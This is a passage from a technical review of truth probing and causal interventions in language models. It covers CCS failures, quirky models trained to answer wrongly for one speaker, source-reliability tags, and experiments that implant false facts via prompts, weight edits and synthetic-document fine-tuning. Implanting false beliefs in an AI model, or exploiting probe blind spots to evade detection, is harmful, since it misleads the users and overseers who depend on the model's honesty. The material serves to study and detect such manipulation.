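The information was almost fully available in Bob's prompts, where a probe fitted directly to the correct answers scored 0.862, against 0.867 in Alice's prompts. The transferred probes therefore probably fell short because their directions did not fit the new prompts exactly. A few datasets were uninformative. On state and provincial capitals, for example, the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling only 0.93, so the model had hardly learned to answer differently as Bob.

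### The correct answer or Alice's answer

Because Alice is always right, the correct answer and the answer Alice would give are the same on every example, including those in Bob's prompts. The model could compute both speakers' answers to every question and then output the one that matches the name. A probe fitted on Alice's prompts would then detect Alice's answer wherever it occurs, rather than truth.

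A test in the opposite direction supports this possibility. Mallen and colleagues fitted probes to Bob's answers in Bob's prompts and applied them to Alice's prompts, where the probes did not track the model's output either. This suggests that Bob's answer stays readable in prompts where the model gives a different one. They interpret the transfer in both directions as evidence for knowledge that does not depend on the context, which seems right. But if a false rule persists across contexts as well as the truth does, persistence alone doesn't identify a truth direction.

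Pretraining gives some reason to prefer the truth interpretation, since the models could answer many of these questions before Alice was introduced, and more capable base models gave better transfer. A direct test would give Alice her own systematic error on questions the model could already answer, so that a truth direction and a direction for Alice's answer would disagree on them. Even a clear result would apply to only one subject at a time, because each model and probe in this study covers a single dataset.

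The researchers also built a detector for untrustworthy answers that needs no examples from Bob. For each new example, it lists the probe outputs from all layers and measures how far they lie from the usual pattern for Alice's easy questions. With the best probes, it separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. The name in the prompt probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the names differed in all 12 datasets, yet the detector was weakest on those where the models' answers for Alice and Bob differed least.

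### Features that flip with the answer

The label-free methods got worse when fitted on more data. CCS recovered 54% of the gap when fitted on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when fitted on all the questions. In Mistral 7B, one of the eight models, varying the wording of the questions instead of using a fixed format reduced the share CCS recovered from 67% to −1%, while the share for ordinary logistic regression rose from 63% to 70%. Additional variation in the prompts seems to interfere with a method that has no labels, as one would expect from Farquhar and colleagues' experiments with planted random words and opinions.

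The film-review experiment with "Banana" and "Shed" can show which features meet the CCS requirement of confident probabilities that sum to one. Let ℓ be +1 when the prompt calls the review positive and −1 when the prompt calls it negative. Let a be +1 or −1 for the correct answer, and let d be +1 or −1 for the random word at the end. The loss below is for a probe that reads the feature with full confidence.

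| Feature | Between the two prompts of a pair | Between questions | CCS loss per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| d (the random word) | stays the same | varies | 1 or 2 |
| ℓ (the stated answer) | flips | does not vary | 0 |
| ℓ × a (whether the stated answer is true) | flips | varies | 0 |
| ℓ × d (stated answer combined with word) | flips | varies | 0 |

For comparison, a probe that always outputs 0.4 has a loss of 0.2. The random word alone is therefore useless to CCS, because both prompts of a pair contain it. The stated answer alone could give a low loss, but the method removes it by subtracting the average activation for each answer. Truth and the combination of answer and word remain, and the loss doesn't distinguish between them. A linear probe can find the combination only if the model has computed it, since no weighted sum of ℓ and d equals their product. Chinchilla-70B's activations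 evidently contained such a direction.

The earlier proof concerned perfect probes with a loss of zero, but Farquhar and colleagues also prove a more general result. Take any probe and any way of sorting the questions into two groups. Wherever the probe's verdict differs from the sorting, replace both of its probabilities, p(x⁺) and p(x⁻), with one minus their value. If they summed to s before, they now sum to 2 − s, which is just as far from one. The new probe follows the arbitrary sorting and has the same loss. (This requires a small correction to the confidence term, which in its original form favours low probabilities over high ones.)

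The feature CCS finds therefore depends on what is prominent in the activations, and sometimes on chance. In the "Banana" experiment, some probes found the random word and others did not, although they differed only in their random starting values. Two standard methods that ignore consistency, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering, also found the word. Across the experiments, CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. Logistic regression with correct labels worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the information about truth, but the label-free methods failed to select it.

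### A character's opinion or a repeated word

The table also suggests a simpler explanation for the experiment in which probes predicted the opinion of a character called Alice (not the Alice of the quirky models). Each prompt stated her opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", and ended with one of the two answers. The stated answer combined with her opinion is +1 exactly when the two words match, so the probe may have detected only whether the same word occurred twice, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

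Another experiment avoids this problem by describing Alice's habits without stating her opinion on the test question. The prompt begins with examples in which she identifies the topics of short texts. She answers correctly unless the topic is a company, when she answers wrongly because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer, although they remained fairly accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means usually gave the correct answer. This is better evidence that a probe can detect a simulated character's answer, even though the effect was less consistent.

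Small changes in prompt wording affected the probes even without a planted feature. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers, label-free probes on Chinchilla-70B were more accurate when the prompt asked for literal answers that avoid common myths. The effect was less systematic in other models. If the probes had isolated the model's knowledge, this instruction should have made little difference.

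These experiments put all these features in the prompts and did not change the models' training data, so they cannot show whether training on unreliable sources produces a direction for reliability. Chinchilla-70B had already learned from the web how people express opinions and when others agree with them, and nobody knows how strongly those opinions correlated with truth in its training text.

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tested whether CCS finds a unique direction. He ran it repeatedly on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, another pretrained model, each time allowing only directions at right angles to all the previous ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds, especially in UnifiedQA, where a probe fitted on all datasets together went from 92% in the first round to 91% in the second. The 20 probes had probably each captured part of the same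 signal rather than 20 separate representations of truth, because both CCS and labelled probes fell to about chance when Roger removed the difference-of-means direction from the activations.

He also found that probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. Random probes average above 50% because the usual scoring reverses all of a probe's answers if its accuracy is below one half. One of the method's authors replied that an improvement from 75% to 95% still removes four fifths of the errors. This is fair, but random probes remain a better baseline than coin flips.

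### Source tags that change later learning

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) planted the reliability of sources in the training data. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on short definitions and question-answer pairs. A definition such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" links a meaningless alias, "xyz", to a famous person, and the meaningless tag "qwerty" stands for the source. The question-answer pairs are about the alias, such as what "xyz" did (queen).

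In the first stage of training, one tag was reliable, meaning that the answers about an alias always fitted the person in its definition. A definition with the other, unreliable tag might link "abc" to Socrates while the answers about "abc" described someone else. Definitions and questions were separate training examples, so the model could only learn which tag was reliable by connecting facts across documents.

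In the second stage, training used definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, but no questions about them. Nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. But the model later answered questions about the new aliases more accurately when their definitions carried the reliable tag. The effect appeared across 20 runs, each with different tags and aliases. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call it implicit meta-learning, because the first stage changed how much the model learned from examples in the second.

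The researchers also varied how often each tag appeared with its usual kind of definition, so some definitions in the training data had a tag that conflicted with their consistency. When the tag did not predict consistency, the model absorbed definitions according to their consistency alone. The tag influenced the model more as it became a better predictor. When it was right for 95% of the people, the model absorbed inconsistent definitions with the reliable tag more than consistent ones with the unreliable tag, so it relied more on the source than on the evidence about the individual statement.

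Learned trust in the reliable tag does not explain all of the model's behavior. When asked directly whom an alias refers to, the model answered better for aliases defined with a brand-new tag than for those defined with the reliable tag. The researchers cannot explain this difference, which disappeared when they trained on both stages together. Pretraining is apparently not necessary for implicit meta-learning, since a small transformer trained from scratch on number lists showed a weak version of it.

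### Reliability without a readable direction

If the model retrieves an alias's source when it answers a question and gives less weight to unreliable sources, a probe should be able to read the source tag from the activations at that point. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this after the first stage, using questions that mention only the alias. They fitted logistic regression probes to predict which tag the alias's definition had carried and tested them on other aliases. The result depended on the word order in the definitions.

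| Order in the definition | More learned from the reliable tag | Probe can read the tag at question time |
|---|---|---|
| tag, alias, person | yes | no |
| alias, tag, person | yes | yes |

If the tag follows the alias, the model is trained directly to produce the tag when it sees the alias, and it can recall this association later. If the tag comes first, the model learns to get from the alias to the person, but nothing trains it to get from the alias back to the tag. This fits the reversal curse, a known weakness in which models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". With the tag first, the probes could not even detect whether an alias had a definition in the training data.

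The model's behaviour depended on reliability in both orders, but the researchers could read the tag from its activations in only one. When the tag came first, reliability probably affected what the model stored during training, while the tag was visible. Gradients, which specify how to change the weights to reduce the loss on an example, may explain this effect. Before the second stage, the researchers compared the gradients of the new definitions with those of the matching questions. The two pointed in more similar directions when the definition had the reliable tag, so an update on such a definition should also improve the answers more.

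Small batches are thought to encourage gradients to align, so the batch-size results give some indirect support for the gradient-alignment explanation. The effect weakened as the batches grew and practically vanished when each update used nearly the whole dataset. But the model also learned less overall in that setting, so this evidence is inconclusive. Alternatively, the tags may affect where the model stores definitions, and it may have learned to retrieve only from the places that hold reliable ones. It is then unclear why a probe could not tell a successful retrieval from an unsuccessful one.

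Reliability could still have had an influence even if a probe for it fails at question time, although the failure makes an explicit lookup less likely. A linear probe could also miss information stored in a nonlinear form. When the probe succeeds with the tag in the middle, it may only have detected a string that used to follow the alias, so its success does not show that the model was using reliability. Source reliability could also affect a truth probe indirectly. If a model stores claims from unreliable sources more weakly, a direction that reflects how firmly a claim is stored will also separate reliable from unreliable sources, even when both have told the truth.

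### False facts implanted in three ways

In the experiments with quirky models, the model could often work out the correct answer anyway. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, instead tried to change what a model treats as true, then checked whether a truth probe classified the new claims as true or false. They used 24 false claims of varying plausibility. The most absurd included the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Others were technical falsehoods about topics such as Roman concrete, invented versions of recent events, and claims about events after the end of the model's training data.

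They planted the claims in Llama 3.3 70B, an instruction-tuned model from Meta, in three ways:

- **Prompting:** they had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim and kept the most effective one.
- **Mechanistic editing:** they used a method called AlphaEdit to change selected weights, after breaking each claim into single-sentence edits.
- **Synthetic documents:** they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other texts that treat the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

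The researchers trained a logistic regression probe on middle-layer activations from 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. They counted a claim as successfully implanted if the probe classified it as true and the real fact it replaced as false. Prompting and synthetic documents both achieved this for most claims, but not for the most absurd ones. The researchers report no comparable success for mechanistic editing, which also did poorly in their behavioural tests.

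When the researchers challenged the prompted models, told them to reason from first principles or had another model argue with them, the models often abandoned the planted claim, even though the probe had classified it as true. At least in this setting, the probe seems to respond to what the prompt supports, whether or not the model would defend it when challenged, which is a reason to be cautious about such probes. Models trained on synthetic documents defended most of the planted claims in the same tests. The probes on quirky models were less swayed by the prompt, but their prompts contained only Bob's name and no argument for his answers.

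### Implanted truths as a control

General-knowledge probes may miss a difference between implanted and genuine facts that another probe could find, so Slocum and colleagues fitted probes specifically to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements. Such a probe might detect how the model acquired a claim rather than whether it is true, because generated documents have their own style and fine-tuning on them may leave traces in the activations.

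To control for this, the researchers implanted 20 true facts and 20 false ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they did not implant. They fitted each probe on 59 of these 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one. A probe that detected only the traces of generated text would misclassify the implanted truths as false. As in a crossed design, truth varies among the implanted facts while the method of acquisition stays the same.

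These probes identified most of the planted falsehoods. They missed only the most plausible claims implanted with synthetic documents, namely all those about events after the model's training data and three of the five about earlier events. The probes still distinguished prompted and edited claims from truths. When the researchers left the implanted truths out of the fitting data, the probes caught more of the false claims about earlier events, though some of this improvement may have come from detecting implantation instead of falsehood.

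The implanted truths may be an incomplete control. The researchers examined one of the probes with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Besides features for true and false, the probe used features that respond to hypothetical scenarios and to how normal a text seems. The generated documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text did. If these words were more common in documents about false claims than in those about true ones, the implanted truths would not fully control for tone.

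Escaping detection also doesn't always show that an implant worked. For events after the training data, the researchers had chosen surprising news, such as the fall of Assad's government in Syria, so the false version was often that nothing had happened. The unedited model already found many of these versions plausible. Across all 24 claims, the probability the unedited model gave the false option predicted most measures of success quite well, with an r² near 0.6. The outcome therefore depended heavily on what the model had learned from the web, which the researchers could measure roughly but had not planted.

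The apparent credibility of the documents made little difference. Replacing fictional experts and institutions with famous ones, or removing them, had no strong effect, while replacing technical language with everyday words weakened some results. A difference in training can explain the apparent conflict with the source-tag experiments. Their first stage taught the model which tag predicted the answers, whereas all sources in the synthetic documents supported the same claim, so the model had no such signal for distinguishing between them.

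### Traces of training order

Models also learn implanted claims later than their older knowledge. *Fresh in memory* (2025) shows that this difference in timing alone can produce a readable direction. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in six stages, each with questions and answers about a different group of famous people. They replaced the names with random aliases, and the groups were otherwise similar. No stage was more truthful than another, so the planted variable was training order.

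The researchers then asked new questions about the aliases and averaged the activations for each stage. The six averages lay in the order of training along one direction. A linear probe told the first group from the last with over 90% accuracy, even for aliases left out when fitting it. Accuracy was at chance when the researchers shuffled the labels, used a model without fine-tuning, or mixed all six groups from the start. Differences in activation size or the model's confidence did not fully account for the result.

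A group's position along the direction reflects recency, amount of training and familiarity, rather than the date when the model first saw it. When the researchers trained again on one of the earlier groups, its average moved to the "most recent" end. Training on a group for 15 passes instead of five also moved its average further toward that end, and groups the model had never seen lay at the opposite end. The effect of extra passes connects training order to the frequency confound in the paired-fact corpus.

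If researchers implant false claims in a pretrained model and compare them with truths from pretraining, a probe could separate the two groups by how recently the model learned them and appear to detect falsehood. The implanted truths in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues also guard against this, since the model learned them at the same stage as the falsehoods. An experiment with planted speakers would have a similar problem if the model trained on all of Alice's answers before any of Bob's.

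Shuffling the data later only partly solves the problem. After 30 further passes over all six groups in mixed order, a newly fitted probe still separated the first group from the last with about 63% accuracy. Training had apparently removed much of the difference, but the loss did not require it to remove the rest. Models can also learn to use this information. One model, fine-tuned to identify which of two stages an alias came from, answered correctly for 79.8% of new aliases, though this does not show that models use the information without being trained to.

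The trace seems to be tied mainly to the names. In another experiment, every alias appeared in both training stages, but with different questions in each. Probes identified a question's stage with only about 60% accuracy, and this signal disappeared after mixed training. Researchers who plant facts can therefore reduce the confound by spreading the statements about each name, true and false, over the whole training run.

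## Causal interventions that test which variable a direction encodes

Even a probe that passes every conflict case shows only that a variable can be read from the activations. To test whether the network uses that variable, researchers change the activations along the probe's direction and measure how the output changes. If they know the process that generated the training corpus, they can calculate how far the output should move for each variable the direction might encode, such as truth value, reliability or topic, whereas with a model trained on web text they can judge only whether the output moved the expected way.

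### Why a readable variable may go unused

In a transformer, each layer adds its result to the activation it receives, so anything an early layer writes, such as the identity of the speaker, stays readable until a later layer cancels it, even if no later computation needs it. Ordinary features can also reveal a variable that training never gave the network a reason to learn. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write text while a hidden variable influenced it. Each of the variable's eight values strengthened a different existing feature of the model. A probe on a control network trained only on text without this influence still guessed the variable's current value better than chance, because all eight features also occur in ordinary text.

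*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a swap along a direction affects the output only if the direction's value differs between the inputs and later computations depend on it. The second condition can easily fail in a feed-forward block, which multiplies its internal activation by a matrix W before passing the result on. If Wv = 0 for a direction v, moving the activation along v changes nothing downstream. In GPT-2 small, W turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so changes along at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect, even though a probe could find truth in any of them.

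### Steering, erasing and swapping

In the formulas below, h is an activation, v is a direction of length one, and h′ is the altered activation that the network goes on to process. Steering adds a multiple of a direction:

h′ = h + α(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

As before, μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations of true and false statements. With α = 1, the step moves μ⁻ to μ⁺. Ravfogel and colleagues steered a Llama model this way. The method is simple, but α has no natural value, and a researcher who tries many values until the output looks right learns little about what the direction encodes.

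Erasing removes the component of the activation along the direction:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Afterwards h′·v is zero for every input. One erasure is seldom enough, because a new probe can often find the same variable along another direction. Iterative nullspace projection repeats the process: researchers fit a linear probe, erase its direction, fit another probe to what remains, and continue until a new probe does no better than chance. If the k erased directions are at right angles, the result is

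h′ = h − (h·v₁)v₁ − … − (h·vₖ)vₖ

Amnesic probing then runs the network on the erased activations. If its predictions worsen more than they do when researchers remove k random directions, the network was using information in the erased directions. Replacing each component with its average over many inputs is often safer than setting it to zero, since zero may be an unusual value for that component.

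Swapping, or an interchange intervention, takes the new value from another input. The researchers run the network on inputs A and B and give B's activation the value that A's has along v:

h′_B = h_B + (h_A·v − h_B·v)v

If v encodes truth value, and A is true while B is false, the network should continue B after the swap as though its statement were true. The swap doesn't require choosing α. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses the same swap but finds v by gradient descent instead of taking it from a probe, adjusting v until the swaps produce the output expected for the variable's new value. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024, *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*).

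All three methods alter a trained network while it runs, whereas the comparison in Jin and Rinard's framework concerns a change to the training data.

### The output that each variable predicts

The numbers in this example come from arithmetic, not from a published experiment. A program writes documents, each containing two statements from one source about one topic, either capitals or minerals. Half of the sources are reliable and state the truth 90% of the time, and the other half state it 10% of the time. Each question has 20 possible answers, and errors are spread evenly across the 19 wrong ones. Half of the documents begin with the source's name.

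Suppose the source is unnamed and its first statement is true. Reliable sources make nine times as many true statements as unreliable ones, so this source is reliable with probability 0.9. The next statement is then true with probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

After a false first statement, the probability is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If the document names a reliable source, the probability is 0.90 whether the first statement was true or false, because the source's reliability is already known.

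The researchers alter the activation at the end of the first statement, and at any other token where the network stores the same variable, such as the name. They then supply the second subject and measure the probability the network assigns to its correct attribute. The table gives these probabilities for a network that predicts as well as possible, after a true first statement about a capital.

| Change to the activations | Next statement true, source unnamed | Next statement true, reliable source named | Next subject |
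|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.90 | a place |
| First statement from true to false | 0.18 | 0.90 | a place |
| Source set to reliable | 0.90 | 0.90 | a place |
| Source set to unreliable | 0.10 | 0.10 | a place |
| Topic from capitals to minerals | 0.82 | 0.90 | a mineral |
| Truth value erased | 0.50 | 0.90 | a place |
| Reliability erased | 0.50 | 0.50 | a place |

Documents with unnamed sources are poor for testing whether a direction encodes truth value or source reliability. Making the statement false gives 0.18 and making the source unreliable gives 0.10, a gap that a slightly oversized steering step could easily close. Erasure gives 0.50 in both cases. In documents that name a reliable source, the same two changes give 0.90 and 0.10. The most informative test would therefore be to find a direction in documents with unnamed sources and then apply it in documents that name a reliable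 one.

Longer documents provide further predictions. If r is the probability that the source is reliable, the next statement is true with probability 0.1 + 0.8r. Each true statement multiplies the odds of a reliable source by nine, and each false one divides them by nine. Turning one true statement into a false one should therefore have less effect as evidence accumulates:

| True statements so far | Probability that the next is true | After making one of them false | After making the source unreliable |
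|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.10 |

A direction would be unlikely to match all of these numbers by accident. In the paired-fact corpus, by contrast, the hidden bit T determines both truth value and reliability, so the predicted output is the same whichever one is changed.

Because a trained network won't predict perfectly, researchers should compare an altered run with the network's own output on a real document that has the intended values. The choice of layer also matters. If the network has already used the first statement to estimate the source's reliability, changing the statement's truth value at a later layer will have no effect. A failed intervention at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the network never uses the variable.

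### Othello and the choice of variable

The best-known precedent is *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which trained a small GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. The network learned to predict legal moves but was never given the board. Legal moves depend on the position of every disc, so the board is a latent variable, and the moves and rules determine its value exactly.

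*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) recounts earlier work that used two training sets, one of about 140,000 real games and one of millions of synthetic games. The researchers fitted a separate probe to each of the 64 squares to classify it as black, white or blank. Linear probes did poorly, but two-layer probes did much better. Changing the represented board could also control the network's behaviour in some situations. The evidence at the time suggested that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

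A 2023 sequel, summarised in *MetaOthello* (2026), found that linear probes work once the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of the two colours and blank. Adding vectors along these directions was enough to change the network's representation of the board. The rules of Othello help to explain why these labels work, because a move is legal if it traps the opponent's discs. The network therefore has to represent whether a disc belongs to the player who moves next, and the disc's colour matters only for determining this.

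Relabelling can make such a difference because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black when m × p = +1 and white when m × p = −1. As with the stated answer and the random word in the film-review prompts, a linear probe can't compute this product from separate directions for m and p, so it fails to predict colour when the data include both players' turns.

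Truth could be hidden in the same way. In the arithmetic corpus of Joshi and colleagues, a network might represent an agent's cluster and whether an answer is usual for that agent. An equation's truth value is the product of these two variables, as the earlier table of four equations shows. A linear truth probe would then fail, even though the network had enough information to compute the truth value. Researchers who know the generator can test such relative variables systematically instead of concluding from one failed probe that the information is absent.

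The Othello result supports the general method, but the board is an easier target than reliability because the moves determine it completely, whereas a few statements only change the odds that a source is reliable. The games also mostly follow one fixed set of rules. *MetaOthello* instead trains on several versions of the rules, so the same moves can lead to different boards. These cases resemble those where truth value and reliability conflict, since the network can determine the latent state from the text only if it also infers which rules apply.

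### A probe that did not change the answer

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, give an example of a readable variable with no apparent effect on the output. They studied Minerva-7B-Instruct, a language model trained from scratch on Italian and English, and presented falsehoods about 25 facts in five ways. The model usually corrected a falsehood when the prompt stated it and asked for the truth. But it went along with 18 of the 25 falsehoods when a question took them for granted, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?"

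The model answered 29 of the 125 prompts wrongly. For 25 of these, the right name, such as "Paris", was still among the ten words that best matched the activations in the later layers. The researchers tried to restore the right answer by erasing directions while the model generated its reply. One direction came from a linear probe they had fitted to 640 other prompts with true and false premises, each matched to a prompt that differed only in the name. Others corresponded to individual words.

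| Direction erased | Replies changed | Right answers restored |
|---|---|---|
| The false name | 22 of 25 | 11 |
| The true name | 12 of 25 | 0 |
| An unrelated word | 3 of 25 | 0 |
| A random direction | 7 of 25 | 0 |
| The truth probe | 3 of 25 | 0 |

Davide and Collovà conclude that a variable that can be read linearly does not necessarily control what the model generates. This is true in general, but their experiment is weak evidence about truth directions. The probe reached 77% accuracy at layer 10, but they applied the erasure in layers 19 to 29, where probes were only about 61% accurate. The model may have used the information before layer 19.

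The erasure result is also what we would expect if the model did use the probe's direction to notice false premises. Erasing the direction would remove the warning, so replies that were already wrong would stay wrong. A better test would be to erase the direction in the 96 prompts that the model answered correctly and see whether the model began to accept the falsehoods. Another would be to steer the 25 failures towards "false premise". With a known generator, the researchers could have calculated in advance that erasing the variable and reversing it should produce different outputs.

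Erasing the false-name direction could also succeed without changing the model's assessment of the premise, because the direction favours one particular word and removing it makes the model less likely to produce that word. As a check on the method, Davide and Collovà erased the true name's direction in 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly, and the true name disappeared from 99 of the replies. The study is a preprint about one model, and 18 of its 25 test cases phrase the falsehood in the same way. It shows that erasing one probe's direction failed in one range of layers, but Minerva could still use a truth direction elsewhere.

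### Activations outside their normal range

Steering can create activations that no natural input would produce. In the worked example with two coordinates, true and false statements averaged +1 and −1 along the truth axis, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Adding three times the difference of means (α = 3) moves the average false statement to −1 + 3 × 2 = 5, eight standard deviations beyond the average true statement. The network's response to such a value may be weak evidence of how it processes ordinary true statements.

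*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examined this problem across several kinds of intervention. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, summarise its main distinction as one between shifts outside the normal range that later computations ignore, which are harmless, and those that activate a pathway natural inputs never use. The latter are misleading because the network may give the expected answer for an unexpected reason.

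In an ordinary network, researchers can't tell which of these has happened, so Liu and Chen planted the misleading pathways themselves. They added units to four pretrained language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each unit computes

a = max(0, u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later layer, u is a direction, and b lies just above the largest value of u·x on any of the test prompts. The unit is therefore silent on all of these prompts, but it can affect the answer when an intervention pushes u·x above b. Some versions sent this signal through existing neurons instead of new units. By switching a pathway off, Liu and Chen could check whether a successful intervention had depended on it.

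Oversized changes often relied on planted pathways. In one experiment, researchers used DAS to find directions in the original models, then applied them with planted pathways present and multiplied the swap by up to four. For the versions that drove neurons outside their usual range, between 39% and 63% of the two Pythia models' successes on a task about choosing "he" or "she" depended mainly on the pathways. Distance from natural activations did not help identify these successes. On this task, nearest-neighbour distance gave AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, so successes that relied on a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine ones did.

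The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. When Liu and Chen restricted later neurons to their natural ranges, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions, including difference-of-means steering with α up to 5, lost more than a typical margin between the two answers. However, their check detected 80 to 94% of the successes that relied on planted pathways when these drove neurons outside their ranges, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. The low rate in unmodified models therefore doesn't rule out interventions that work through unusual combinations of neuron values.

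For a truth direction, researchers can reduce the risk by keeping α near 1 or by swapping in values from real inputs. They can also compare the results with the table of predicted outputs. At α = 3, a direction that happens to push the probability from 0.82 to 0.18 should still leave it at 0.90 after a named reliable source.

### Erasing one variable and damaging another

Erasure goes wrong most easily when variables are correlated. In the earlier two-coordinate example, with truth on the first axis and agent type on the second, the difference of means was (2, 4.8) at a correlation of 0.8. Erasing that direction removes the following share of the signal along each axis:

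truth: 2² / (2² + 4.8²) = 15%

agent type: 4.8² / (2² + 4.8²) = 85%

A researcher who erased this direction, believing it encoded truth, would remove most of the information about agents and leave most of the information about truth. If the output then changed, the researcher would naturally conclude that the network relies on truth, even if it relied only on agents. A new probe wouldn't reveal the mistake, because true and false statements have the same average activation after the erasure. A logistic regression fitted to the same kind of data would therefore give every statement a 50% probability of being true, even though most of the information about truth would remain.

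If the researchers balance truth and agent type before fitting, the difference of means is (2, 0), and erasing it leaves agent type unchanged. But if the network represents the two variables along overlapping directions, erasing one will remove part of the other however the researchers choose their examples. Researchers should therefore check that an erasure leaves the network's predictions about the other variables unchanged. In the table above, after truth value is erased, the network should still predict a place as the next subject, and the probability after a named reliable source should stay at 0.90.

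Erasure can also miss a real effect. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that some normally inactive components take over when researchers disable others. If researchers erase reliability at one position and a later layer recovers it from the source's name, the output may hardly change. They would then have to erase reliability at every position and layer where the network could recover it, which increases the risk of damaging something else.

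### Swaps that work through a dormant pathway

Swapping avoids choosing an arbitrary α, but Makelov and colleagues describe how it can make an unused variable look important. Their example is a toy network that copies its input. The network has three internal numbers, and its output is a weighted sum of them. The table shows the network with inputs 1 and 5, and then with input 1 after a swap replaces the internal value along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the value from input 5.

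| | Input 1 | Input 5 | Input 1 after the swap | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal number 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Internal number 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Internal number 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Output | 1 | 5 | 5 | |

The swap changes the output from 1 to 5, as if the direction carried the input to the output. But the third number, which normally carries it, stays at 1. The first number differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output, and the second can affect the output but is zero for every natural input. The swap uses the difference in the first number to make the second nonzero. If the first number recorded truth value in a form that could be read but that the model didn't use, DAS could combine it with a dormant direction and produce a truth direction that appears to be causal.

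Makelov and colleagues report a case in GPT-2 small. Given an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John hands over some milk, the model names Mary as the recipient. DAS found a direction in a feed-forward layer that seemed to carry the position of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that swapping activations along this direction reduced the gap between the two names' scores by 46.7%, while swapping the layer's entire activation increased it by 8%. A direction with a much larger effect than its whole layer is suspicious. But this comparison alone doesn't identify an illusion, because the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine, at another site, also had a larger effect than a full swap there.

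Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as discoveries about how networks distribute information. They also question the experimental evidence. Interchange accuracy in the feed-forward layers was between 0% and 4.2%, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the original sentences right. They think the search failed to find anything, because the directions almost never flip the answer. Makelov and colleagues measured the change in scores instead, which can be large without reversing the answer. Wu and colleagues' criticism of the strength of the GPT-2 example is fair, but it does not affect the mathematics of the toy network.

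Another objection is that the test for illusions seems to reject a genuine direction. Makelov and colleagues remove the component of a direction that the output weights map to zero, then repeat the swap with the remainder. If the effect shrinks greatly, they count the direction as illusory. Wu and colleagues apply this test to the third number in the toy network, which everyone agrees is genuine. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and the remainder is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along the full direction raises the output from 1 to 5, but swapping with the remainder raises it only to 1.8.

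However, this result depends on the remainder's length being only 0.45. Wu and colleagues note that the original test rescales the remainder, and claim that rescaling makes the problem worse. For this network, the opposite happens. With a remainder of length one, the output is 5 and the effect doesn't shrink at all. But the illusory direction's effect doesn't shrink either, because a network with one output has only one direction that affects that output. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works in a real feed-forward layer with hundreds of outputs.

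The dispute is partly about what researchers want to claim. Whether the pathway is normally dormant matters a great deal if they claim that the network uses the direction to represent truth, but not if they claim only that the direction can control the output. Liu and Chen draw the same distinction, and their experiments with planted pathways show that an intervention can work through a dormant pathway when one is available. On the pronoun task, when DAS trained on models with pathways that drove neurons outside their ranges, 81 to 100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. On a task about singular and plural verbs, where the natural signal is strong, the share was at most about 7% in GPT-2 but much higher in the larger models.

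They also tested a remedy in GPT-2, adding a penalty during the search when later activations moved away from those of natural inputs with the same answer. On the pronoun task, this reduced the share of successes that depended on the out-of-range pathways from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, while the overall success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they also barred DAS from using the genuine directions, nearly all of its remaining successes still came from planted pathways. These experiments show what DAS does when a shortcut exists, but they don't measure how often networks contain one.

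When the generator is known, researchers can fit a swap on one kind of document and test it on another. They might search for a direction that changes 0.82 to 0.18 in documents with one statement from an unnamed source, then apply it without further fitting to documents with named sources and to longer documents. A dormant pathway could still match one predicted value, but it would be unlikely to give 0.90, 0.50 and 0.82 in the documents where each is predicted unless it responded to the rest of the context as the natural computation does.

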